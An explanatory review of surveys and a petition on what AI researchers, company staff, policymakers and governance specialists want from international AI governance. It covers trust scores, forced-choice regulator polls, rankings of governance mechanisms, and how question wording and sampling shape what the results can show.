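# What AI researchers, company staff, policymakers and governance experts want from international AI governance: the survey evidence

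## What the surveys ask, and of whom

International AI governance is the set of rules, bodies and agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that bind or coordinate more than one state. It includes voluntary codes that companies in several countries follow, and it would include a treaty with inspectors. Most of the debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some of it is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Several leading companies are openly trying to build AGI.

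Since 2019, a small number of surveys have collected the views of people who build, study or regulate AI systems. The survey teams put different questions to different people, and a person's answer to one question often poorly predicts their answer to another. Quoting the answers as one body of expert opinion, as commentators often do, is therefore a simplification at best.

### The arrangements

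The lightest arrangement is a voluntary standard, which companies follow without being legally required to. In July 2023 the US government agreed safeguards of this kind with seven leading AI companies, and later that year the G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers (Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). US federal policy still leans towards voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and states that it does not create a mandatory licence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

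*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes how voluntary practices can become law. Companies experiment, some of the experiments become accepted best practice, standards bodies draw on that practice, and legislators put the standards into law. The paper adds that these steps often happen in parallel.

A national regulator has legal powers only inside one country. The European Union's AI Act is hard to place in this category. For a company in Paris it works like ordinary regulation, with fines, but it also binds many states and so counts as international governance.

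The United States and China hold roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose report Tanner and colleagues summarise. A deal between the two could therefore cover most of this hardware, but it would exclude nearly every other government. A UN-led process includes far more of them, and all 193 member states had a seat at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. However, the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and the co-chairs of the 40-member scientific panel that informs it deliberately make no policy recommendations. China is meanwhile building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it.

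An international agency would go further than a forum, with a permanent staff and perhaps powers of inspection. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites. Three co-founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent for "superintelligence" in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that a single body probably could not do the job and that a "regime complex" is more likely, meaning a patchwork of overlapping institutions with no one in charge. If that is right, a survey that makes people pick one institution forces a choice between institutions that may well coexist.

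A treaty with verification is, in theory, the most demanding option. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a version in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. The signatories would need evidence of compliance that all of them trust, and conditions for raising the cap later. They would also want a way to withdraw, for which Finke suggests four months' notice. Even this treaty would not stop progress, since better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models under the cap.

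The last item, an agreed slowdown, is an aim that governments could pursue through a bilateral deal, a treaty or some other instrument. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement requesting US support for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories want that option to exist, but this leaves open whether and when they would want it used. Someone could also easily want slower progress while disliking every instrument that might deliver it.

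### The people

In these surveys, an "expert" is anyone included for their knowledge of AI or its governance, and each research team decides who qualifies. An "elite" respondent is someone with more influence than most people over policy or AI development, such as a legislator or a senior company employee. The respondents fall roughly into four groups.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI researchers' closeness to the technology lets them spot new risks and devise fixes. Researchers can also choose their employers and put pressure on them. In 2018, for example, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Defense Department computer vision project. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, caution that their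 respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill in forecasting or an understanding of the non-technical forces that shape AI's course. Expertise in a field such as image recognition also gives researchers no special insight into how an inspectorate works.

Company staff have power to act, or at least work near people who do, because their employers decide what to train, test and release. They also have an interest in the outcome. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. This applies to company staff more than to most, although employees who ask for restraint on their employer's main product may be more credible because they are speaking against an obvious interest.

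The third group, policymakers and security officials, has a different kind of power. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) justifies surveying them with the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that many conflicts stem more from how decision-makers perceive their situation than from the situation itself. On this view, officials' beliefs about AI matter even when they are wrong, because officials will act on them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers local policymakers, whose opinions matter for domestic rules but who don't negotiate treaties.

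Governance and foreign policy specialists know how states bargain and why agreements fail. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal, 2026) drew its respondents from the membership of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, and from a network of partner institutes abroad.

The surveys don't always separate respondents cleanly by sector. Schuett and colleagues let respondents select more than one, and *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) put EU officials, academics, think-tank staff and a couple of industry people on a single panel.

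### Five kinds of question

A trust question measures confidence in a named actor. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that certain organisations were "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and to rate their trust in each to do so in the public's interest, from 0 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal). Each respondent rated five organisations, which the survey software picked at random. Because the question has respondents assume that the organisations hold this power, it doesn't measure whether they think the organisations should have it.

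In an agreement question, respondents rate how much they agree with a statement. Schuett and colleagues presented 50 statements about what AGI developers should do, with a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This format doesn't require respondents to weigh one statement against another, so they can endorse all 50.

Forced-choice questions make respondents pick one option, which reveals priorities that agreement questions do not show but leaves second preferences unrecorded. In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab, working with Axios and Syracuse University, asked US computer science professors who should regulate AI. The options included Congress, the White House, the private sector, a global organisation or treaty, and a new federal agency, which Syracuse University Today's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* (2023) calls a "Department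 of AI". Because "global organisation" and "treaty" were a single option, the results cannot separate supporters of one from supporters of the other.

Questions about desired pace cover the speed of AI development but not institutions. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, with five answers from "much slower" to "much faster". They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption simplifies the question, but it also removes the main practical worry about slowing down, which is that a rival might not.

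Expectation questions are about what will happen. CFR's questionnaire, the *AI Global Order Survey*, has a slider for how coherent or fragmented international AI governance will be by 2035. It runs from all major countries adhering to common rules with enforcement to each running its own competing framework. A respondent who expects fragmentation may still strongly want common rules. Ojanen and colleagues separated forecasts from wishes by having their panellists rate the same statement twice, once for how likely it was and once for how desirable.

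Some questions fall between these types. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MIT-led study, asked experts who is most responsible for addressing various AI risks. Naming a company does not necessarily show trust in it, since an expert may hold a company responsible for a danger because they do not trust it to deal with the danger unprompted.

A person's answer to one of the five questions may not predict their answers to the others. For example, a hypothetical machine learning researcher might give the UN the highest score for trust because she believes it would use power over AI for the public good. Asked to choose only one regulator, she might still choose a national agency, because her own government, unlike the UN, could send someone into a data centre tomorrow. She might strongly agree that outside auditors should examine AI laboratories, and want progress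 to be somewhat slower. She might also expect no treaty by 2035 because she doubts that Washington and Beijing would sign one.

Her answers are consistent, but a journalist who saw only the first could call her a supporter of global governance, and one who saw only the second could call her an opponent. A campaigner for a treaty to slow AI might count her fourth answer as support, although nobody asked her about one.

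### Samples and bases

A sampling frame is the list of people from which a survey team draws its invitees. Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so teams build their own lists. Zhang and colleagues used researchers who had a paper accepted at either of two leading machine learning conferences. O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 articles from an online repository, extracted the names of 165,226 authors and wrote to a random sample of them. Other teams work without a sampling frame. In a purposive sample, the team selects people for their knowledge, as Schuett and colleagues did. In a convenience sample, the team surveys people it can easily reach. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did this through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others.

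The response rate is the share of invited people who answered. For Zhang and colleagues it was 17% (524 of 3,030). Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from those who do not. A low response rate allows for this bias but does not prove it exists, and a high rate among hand-picked invitees gives no information about people who were not invited.

Interpreting a percentage requires knowing its base, the number of people who answered that question, which can be far smaller than the headline sample. Grace and colleagues had 2,778 participants but gave many questions only to random subsets, to keep the survey short. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, of which 237 addressed every section.

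### The main studies

Two of the studies use the Delphi method, in which organisers question a panel over several rounds and usually report results back between rounds so that members can reconsider. Ojanen and colleagues used a Policy Delphi, which aims to map disagreement rather than push the panel towards consensus. Generation Lab ran its poll more than once, and writers who cite "the" poll may mean either the summer wave, with 213 respondents, or the *AI Expert Survey* of October 2023, with 216. *Pacing the Frontier* is a petition, so it has no sample and no way to record opposition, but it belongs beside the surveys because people cite it for the same purpose.

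Years are those of the fieldwork, except for the MIT-led study and the petition, where they are years of publication.

| Year | Study | Group | Respondents | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | AI researchers | 524 | Trust; agreement |
| 2023 | Schuett and colleagues | AGI developers' staff, academics, civil society | 51 | Agreement |
| 2023 | Generation Lab | US computer science professors | 213 (summer wave) | Choice |
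| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | AI researchers | 2,778 | Desired pace; expectation |
| 2024 | Ojanen and colleagues | European officials, academics, think tanks, industry | 29 | Desirability and expectation |
| 2024 | O'Donovan and colleagues | AI researchers | 4,260 | Concerns; agreement |
| 2026 | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | US national security practitioners | 111 | Agreement; priorities; expectation |
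| 2026 | Brandt and Segal | Foreign policy specialists | 362 | Expectation |
| 2026 | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | International AI experts | 272 | Expected harms; responsibility |
| 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Company staff | Over 1,000 signatories | Support for one request |

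## Trust: which actors AI researchers would rely on to manage AI

Trust is the expectation that someone will act well in a matter you can't fully check or control. Social scientists usually split it into parts, and Zhang and colleagues list capability, reliability and benevolence among the common ones. Their own question is about benevolence and integrity, and takes an organisation's influence over AI as given. By contrast, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in government by averaging three items, two of which are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone who thinks their government is well-meaning but weak would rate it high on benevolence and low on power.

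Trust also differs from authorisation, which means wanting an actor to hold legal power, for example to license AI systems or to inspect data centres and fine their owners. People can trust an actor without wanting it to have such power, or want it to keep its power even though they distrust it. Zhang and colleagues measured only trust, but surveys can measure the two separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the public in several countries, asks respondents to rate their general confidence in the UN separately from its questions on AI policy.

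### Machine learning researchers in 2019

Zhang and colleagues ran their survey from 16 September to 13 October 2019. Most invitees had a paper accepted in 2018 at one of the field's two largest general conferences: NeurIPS, which is short for Neural Information Processing Systems, or the International Conference on Machine Learning. Others had published there in 2015 and answered an earlier survey. Of the 524 who responded (17% of those invited), 434 rated the organisations. Because each person rated only five, most organisations' scores come from about 100 to 130 people.

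Compared with a random sample of 446 people who had not replied, respondents were more likely to work in academia (80% against 68%) and were cited less. About 54% of respondents worked in North America, 33% in Europe and 12% in Asia, and 91% were men. "AI researchers" here therefore means mostly male academics in Western countries who publish on machine learning.

Trust scores in the table range from 0 to 3, where 1 means "not too much" trust and 2 means "a fair amount". The right-hand column gives comparable scores from a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults.

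| Actor | Researchers, 2019 (number of ratings) | US public, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 (104) | 1.35 |
| Intergovernmental AI research organisation, similar to CERN | 2.08 (114) | 1.30 |
| European Union | 1.98 (114) | – |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 (103) | 1.35 |
| United Nations | 1.74 (122) | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 (113) | – |
| Microsoft | 1.43 (118) | 1.26 |
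| DeepMind | 1.37 (99) | – |
| Google | 1.35 (131) | 1.20 |
| Own government (researchers outside the US) | 1.33 (100) | – |
| Apple | 1.05 (117) | 1.19 |
| US government | 0.94 (113) | 1.05 |
| Amazon | 0.88 (108) | 1.22 |
| Own military (researchers outside the US) | 0.83 (106) | – |
| US military (researchers in the US) | 0.73 (56) | 1.56 |
| Tencent | 0.69 (116) | – |
| Facebook | 0.58 (104) | 0.78 |
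| Alibaba | 0.57 (131) | – |
| Baidu | 0.50 (134) | – |
| Chinese government | 0.38 (115) | – |
| Chinese military (researchers in the US) | 0.30 (60) | – |
| University researchers | – | 1.56 |

The AI body modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was hypothetical. The questionnaire's example of a scientific organisation was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society. The Partnership on AI is a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups.

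Zhang and colleagues describe researchers' trust in international organisations as high, and it was high relative to the other actors listed. But only the scientific organisations and the CERN-like body scored above the "fair amount" mark, and the UN fell short of it. The UN's lead over OpenAI was 0.24 points, roughly twice its standard error, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. Researchers also disagreed more about the UN than about the CERN-like body. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 for the UN and 0.6 for the CERN-like body, so some respondents probably trusted the UN a great deal and others hardly at all.

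The EU scored significantly higher than the UN, but it's unclear what respondents were rating. The questionnaire gave only the name "European Union", which the research team meant to cover the EU's government, institutions within its borders such as universities, or both. One respondent could easily have been rating the European Commission and another a laboratory in Munich.

### Where the researchers studied and worked

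The largest regional differences are in trust in the Chinese government and Chinese technology companies. Respondents with a first degree from a US university gave the Chinese government an average trust score of 0.14, compared with 1.30 from those with a first degree from a Chinese university. For Chinese technology companies, the averages were 0.46 and 1.29. The Chinese-educated group also gave Western companies higher scores than the US-educated group did (1.56 against 1.16), so part of the gap reflects greater trust in general.

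The two groups were much closer on international bodies. US-educated respondents gave the UN an average of 1.73 and Chinese-educated respondents gave it 1.85. For the CERN-like body, the averages were 2.13 and 2.09. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants an institution that both countries' scientists could accept. But the evidence is thin, because each average comes from 12 to 25 people, and respondents with Chinese degrees don't necessarily work in China. Only researchers working in the US or China rated the two countries' militaries, and just 10 of those 126 ratings came from researchers in China.

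Broader regions differed less. Respondents with a first degree from Asia rated the EU 2.15 on average, higher than those educated in Europe (1.96) or North America (1.68). Those educated in Europe gave the UN its highest average rating (1.81), and those educated in Asia gave it the lowest (1.58). Each figure is based on about 25 to 40 people, so the order could well change in a new sample.

Where researchers worked made little difference to their trust overall. Those in industry did not trust technology companies noticeably more than academics did, and they gave Google a slightly lower score (1.25, against 1.40 from academics).

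### Military work and publication

Researchers gave militaries low trust scores, but their opposition to military work depended on the application. Zhang and colleagues asked each respondent about two of three applications that researchers in their country might develop for its military or intelligence agencies. Of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select targets and fire without further human input once activated, 58% strongly opposed the work and another 16% somewhat opposed it. Strong opposition was 20% for surveillance tools and only 6% for logistics software, which might manage the transport of food and weapons. Supporters of work on logistics software clearly outnumbered opponents.

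Opponents then said what they would do if their own organisation took on the work. Of everyone who considered autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Threatening to resign is easier in a questionnaire than at work, so these figures probably overstate what would happen. But Google staff had already acted on similar objections, and the company let its Project Maven contract lapse after their petition. In the survey, 59% of respondents supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

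Researchers were also willing to accept some limits on their own work. Zhang and colleagues defined "pre-publication review" as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that might do harm. The discussion would have to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change what the team publishes. After considering how much of researchers' time this would take, 59% agreed that machine learning institutions should practise it and about a third disagreed. Most respondents (84%) thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.

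The reviewers in this scheme would be the researchers' own universities, companies and government laboratories. Support for it is consistent with the high score for scientific organisations, since both suggest that researchers would like their profession to supervise itself. This support is weak evidence that they want outside control, and no evidence that they want international control.

### The US public in 2018

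American adults in 2018 ranked these actors very differently. They trusted the US military and university researchers most, at 1.56 each, whereas machine learning researchers working in the US gave the military 0.73. The public gave the UN 1.06, compared with 1.74 from the researchers. Researchers working in the US gave the UN 1.77, so the gap isn't due to those working in other countries. Both the public and the researchers trusted Facebook less than any other US technology company.

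The public's ranking partly reflects which questions the survey asked about each actor. Respondents rated their confidence in some actors to develop AI, in others to manage it, and in a few to do each. They rated the UN only on managing AI and the US military only on developing it, so the survey doesn't show how much the public would trust the military to manage AI. The original report, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (2019), presents the two sets of results separately. Americans put most trust in the military and universities to build AI, but trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government to manage it.

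The public rated seven actors or types of actor on both questions, and six of them scored higher for developing AI, by between 0.09 and 0.16 points, according to the scores that Zhang and colleagues reproduce. A rough adjustment of that size would still leave the military well ahead of the UN, whose score was 0.50 lower. The military's general prestige probably explains more of the gap than the difference between the questions does. Zhang and colleagues point out that 83% of US adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's interest generally.

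### What has changed since 2019

These results are dated. The survey took place three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Anthropic was not founded until 2021. Facebook has since become Meta, and Google has merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. OpenAI began as a non-profit and had announced its move to a "capped-profit" structure only six months before the survey. It has since turned its business into a public benefit corporation, so its 2019 score of 1.50 is weak evidence of how researchers see the company today.

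The public institutions have changed at least as much. In 2019 the EU had no AI Act and the UN had no scientific panel or Global Dialogue on AI, so respondents were mostly rating general reputations. Respondents today could judge both institutions on their AI records, which could move the scores in either direction. Publication norms have also changed. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require statements on the wider impact of papers, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after reviewers advised it.

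The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed experts more recently for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 US-based experts responded, about one in eight of those emailed. Pew drew them from the speakers and authors at 21 conferences, which included NeurIPS but also trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit, and it counted people who work on AI's business uses, social impact or ethics as experts. This group is much broader than Zhang's, but it excludes everyone outside the US.

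*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the experts' answers with those of 5,410 US adults. Among the experts, 53% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The public was slightly more sceptical, at 62% and 59%. The remaining respondents weren't all confident, since Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2025) for the public also offered "some" confidence and "not sure" as answers.

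The 2024 question about governments includes the word "effectively", so it is partly about competence, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out in 2019. A low score in 2019 meant that researchers doubted a government's motives, but in 2024 it could come from experts who had no problem with those motives and thought the government's regulators lacked competence.

Trust in companies varied more by employer in Pew's survey than in Zhang's. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. One possible reason is that Pew's private-sector group includes people who sell or apply AI, whereas Zhang's industry researchers all published at academic conferences. Attitudes may also have hardened in the five years between the surveys, and the results can't separate these explanations.

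McClain and colleagues also found that experts, like the public, were more often worried that the US government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. As a group, the experts had little faith in the government as a regulator but still wanted it to regulate more. This is good evidence that people can want an institution to have power over AI while doubting that it will use that power well.

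Confidence in a government also depends on who is running it. In August 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, after the change of administration, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to do so, as The Next Web (2026) reports. The questions were not identical, but Republicans had gone from being the less trusting party to the more trusting one. An agency's legal powers normally outlast an election, so trust that changes with the administration is a poor guide to whether people want the agency to exist.

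Pew Research Center's two confidence questions for experts covered only American institutions. Its international work covers the general public. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), its study of 25 countries, found that more people trusted the EU to regulate AI than trusted the US or China. Trust among the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 followed a similar order.

### The RAND survey of US adults

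In these trust surveys, the question that comes closest to covering an international body with real control over AI was put to the American public. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults that RAND, a US research organisation, carried out in March and April 2025. In it, 78% of respondents rated the importance of oversight in general at 6 or more out of 10. Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

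"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose one of the other options, more than half picked either the multinational or the public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as declining to answer, which is plausible because the list had no "don't know" option. But it could just as well mean "I don't trust any of these", in which case the most common view was distrust of every institution listed.

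In a statistical model of these choices, each extra point of importance that a respondent gave to oversight was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and about 12% higher odds of choosing the US government. Respondents who were more concerned about Chinese dominance in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. Many Americans evidently share both concerns, since 72% of the same sample rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025).

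To "manage and operate" an AI system is to run it, which is not quite the same as regulating it. A power company runs a reactor, while a nuclear inspectorate checks the reactor and can shut it down. Respondents who would like several countries to run advanced AI together would not necessarily want an international inspectorate.

### From trust to a regulator

Researchers who trust international organisations don't necessarily want an international regulator, though campaigners for a global agency have an obvious reason to infer that they do. Whether they do depends on what task the researchers had in mind, what they were comparing, and which powers they imagined the organisation having.

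**Trust may depend on the task.** Shaping the development and use of AI could mean funding research, publishing standards, running a laboratory or enforcing a law. The international option that researchers trusted most was a body like CERN, which runs particle accelerators and is not a regulator. Some respondents may have rated it highly because they would like to work there. The task made a large difference in the answers on military work, where 74% opposed building autonomous weapons for their country's military but only 14% opposed building logistics software for it. Attitudes to the UN may depend just as much on what it would be doing.

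In 2019 these researchers rated the UN well above the US government on trust to use influence over AI for the public good. We don't know whether they would also have rated it above a national AI agency, because the list included governments, militaries and companies but no specialised national regulator, such as an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration. Respondents also rated each actor separately, whereas the professors in Generation Lab's 2023 poll had to choose between them. Nor do high trust scores necessarily show who respondents thought should regulate AI. Scientific societies like the AAAI scored higher than the UN, but I suspect few respondents meant that these societies should regulate AI ahead of the UN.

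The question did not mention powers such as inspection, licensing or fines, or any loss of national control. Such details matter to the US public, at least. *AI Governance*, from the newsletter fathomai, reports that Americans split nearly evenly on international coordination to manage a slowdown of AGI development, and that support fell further when respondents were told the US would give up some control over its own AI decisions. Researchers might be less put off, since they trust the UN more and nearly half of this sample worked outside North America, but Zhang and colleagues did not ask them about that trade-off.

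One item in their survey was about a binding international instrument. Respondents rated, again from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues over the next ten years. Developing treaties to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons scored 2.47. So these researchers were not against international law on AI in principle, although most of them already opposed this type of weapon, and most other issues scored about as high.

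Reducing the risks of US-China competition over AI scored lowest, at 1.77. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have thought these risks were real but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would help. If so, they were sceptical about cooperation between the two countries whose support an international regulator would need most. The trust question could not measure this scepticism, because respondents had to assume that each organisation was already in a position to shape AI.

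## Choice: a national regulator, a global body or neither

Governments have to choose between institutions because the money, staff and political attention they devote to one are not available for another. Survey respondents face a little of that trade-off when they are made to choose between institutions, but not when they rate each one separately. If a professor would accept either a national agency or a global one, separate agreement questions would show that she approves of both, but only a forced choice would show which she wants first.

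### Five plans, all fairly popular

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) shows how little can be concluded from separate ratings. The project, an international network of futures researchers, ran an online questionnaire from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Participants could read each other's comments and revise their own answers until the deadline. The project recruited diplomats, lawyers, politicians, futurists and ethicists as well as AI specialists. It defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems as well as humans or better.

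The survey drew sign-ins from 338 people in 65 countries, but only 229 answered any questions. A later summary, The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2025), describes a survey of 335 people, roughly a third of whom must have answered no questions.

Participants rated how effective each of five global arrangements would be.

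| Arrangement | High or very high | Low or very low | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body, assisted by specialised AI systems | 51% | 20% | 179 |
| UN AGI agency, with some functions at other UN bodies and the World Trade Organization | 47% | 24% | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that no one owns | 45% | 25% | 187 |
| Most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, under a treaty | 42% | 36% | 180 |
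| UN AI agency with separate divisions for AGI and narrower AI | 41% | 26% | 190 |

Two points separated a UN agency from a nearly opposite plan, an AGI that emerges from many developers and belongs to nobody. On average, participants rated slightly more than two of the five plans highly. Only the treaty on chips stands out, because many more people thought it would fail.

Some participants also seem to have forecast what would happen instead of judging how effective a plan would be. One wrote about decentralised AGI, "This will probably happen anyway." The order of the questions may also have helped the UN options. Six sets of questions on the design of AGI governance came before the plans, and four of those sets were about how a UN agency should certify national licences. Many participants had therefore probably spent some time designing the agency before they judged its effectiveness.

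According to the Millennium Project, most of the panel agreed that AGI governance must be both global and national. The best-known forced-choice question in this field did not include "both" as an option.

### What US professors chose in 2023

Generation Lab ran the summer wave of its poll of computer science professors by email between 14 July and 6 August 2023. Newsio's *Computer science experts say US should create new fed agency* (2023) quotes the question as "What is the best entity to regulate AI". Most of the percentages below come from Axios' *Exclusive survey*, but the figure for "cannot be regulated" comes from Newsio, which puts it two points below the figure for Congress.

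| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| New federal agency (a "Department of AI") | 37% |
| Global organisation or treaty | 22% |
| Congress | 16% |
| Irrelevant: AI cannot be regulated | about 14% |
| White House | 4% |
| Private sector | 3% |

These figures add up to 96%. Axios also reports that about one in six respondents said AI either can't or shouldn't be regulated, so "shouldn't" may account for most of the remaining 4%.

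The professors surveyed worked at 65 of the top 100 US computer science programmes. Axios reports 213 professors, Newsio 215 and Generation Lab's *A.I. Experts Survey* 218. The discrepancy hardly matters, since one percentage point is about two professors.

A new US agency was the professors' most common choice, but 63% gave some other answer, so Axios's headline that experts favour an agency is true only of the largest group. The agency's 15-point lead over the global option is too large to put down to chance, but the global option's 6-point lead over Congress could be due to chance.

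The list also split the national vote among three US public institutions, which together received 57%. A professor who wanted legislation could reasonably have picked either "Congress" or "Department of AI", because a new federal department would need an act of Congress. A single answer, "the US government", would probably have beaten the global option by more than two to one. A list with one national answer and three global ones (such as a treaty, a UN agency and a club of democracies) could have made support for the global side look weak instead.

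The professors who said AI cannot be regulated were judging feasibility, so some of them may still have wanted regulation. Only the 3% who chose the private sector clearly preferred to leave regulation to companies.

The survey did not include a question about why so many preferred a national regulator, but other answers suggest a possible reason. More respondents were worried about AI causing discrimination and bias (42%) than about mass unemployment (22%), and national law already deals with discrimination. Professors who had been thinking about engineered pathogens or an arms race might have preferred a global body.

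The poll reflects the summer of 2023, when the EU's AI Act was not yet law and no government had opened an AI safety institute. The White House had only a blueprint for an AI bill of rights and some voluntary commitments from companies. Neither of the two most popular answers, a federal AI agency and a global organisation or treaty to regulate AI, existed yet.

### If the professors could have chosen both

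If Generation Lab had also offered the answer "both a US regulator and a global body", some of the 57% who chose a US institution would have picked it. So would some of the 22% who chose the global option, since presumably few of them wanted the US to have no regulator.

The table shows two invented cases in which some people switch to "both" and everyone else's answer stays the same. In the first, half of the global group and a third of the national group switch. In the second, most of the global group (18 of its 22 points) and about a tenth of the national group (6 of its 57 points) switch.

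| | Global only | Both | US institution only | Any global body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As asked in 2023 | 22% | not offered | 57% | 22% |
| Many would like both | 11% | 30% | 38% | 41% |
| Few in the national group would | 4% | 24% | 51% | 28% |

In the first case, one newspaper could report 11% support for a global regulator and another could report 41%, even though both were describing the same professors with unchanged opinions. The share who would accept a global body in some form could be anywhere from 22% to 79%, depending on how many of the national group also wanted one but did not have that preference recorded.

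This range assumes that everyone who chose the global option would stick with a global body, but some might switch if offered a different new answer. One Millennium Project participant proposed copying civil aviation, where each country licenses and inspects under its own rules and a UN body coordinates them. Professors who chose the global option mainly because they wanted countries' rules to match might well prefer this to a global regulator.

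So the 22% is best read as the share of professors whose first priority was global. It is a poor estimate of how many would support a global body, and it isn't evidence that the other 78% rejected the idea.

### Rankings by civil society and European specialists

Asking people to rank options, rather than choose one, also records their second and third preferences. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, two think tanks, Renaissance Numérique and The Future Society, asked civil society organisations to rank ten governance mechanisms. *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 44 organisations, including research institutes and advocacy groups. The organisers drew up the list by condensing proposals from 61 participants at a side event, first to 15 and then to 10.

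An organisation's first choice earned 10 points, its second 9, and so on. The scores are averages.

| Mechanism | Score |
|---|---|
| Legally binding "red lines" against certain high-risk or uncontrollable systems | 7.25 |
| Mandatory independent audits, with penalties for breaking safety commitments | 6.52 |
| Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society, including from the Global South | 4.73 |
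| Support for the network of AI safety and security institutes | 4.36 |
| Regular independent scientific reports | 4.21 |
| Large "AI for Good" collaborations | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular high-level AI summits | 3.16 |

Jeanmaire and colleagues overstate the result when they describe "overwhelming consensus" on legally binding measures. If every organisation ranked red lines, a score of 7.25 means an average position between third and fourth. That average could come from every organisation placing red lines third or fourth, or from many placing them first and others near the bottom.

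Some organisations evidently did not rank all ten mechanisms, since the scores add up to about 49 and complete rankings would add up to 55. Unranked mechanisms received no points, so the low scores at the bottom of the table partly reflect organisations that ranked only their favourites.

The ranking shows fairly clearly that respondents favoured enforcement. Rules with legal force came top, and summits, which produce declarations, came last. It is less clear whether respondents wanted national or international rules, because the wording of the top item fits red lines in either a national statute or a worldwide treaty. The most obviously international items (the network of institutes, the scientific reports and the summits) all finished in the lower half, but they are also among the least binding measures on the list. An organisation that wanted a binding treaty would have had good reason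 to rank them low.

Forcing people to rank options can also produce an order they don't hold. In the first round of their 2024 Delphi study, Ojanen and colleagues asked European specialists to rank five aspects of AI governance by importance. Random answers would have given each aspect an average rank of about 3. The actual averages ranged from 2.81, for transparency and fairness, to 3.14, for citizen participation. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts who like citizen participation still put technical measures ahead of it when they have to choose, but with 21 or 22 respondents, a gap this small could easily be chance. Panellists complained that ranking was hard because they valued many of the options equally, and the researchers dropped rankings from the second round.

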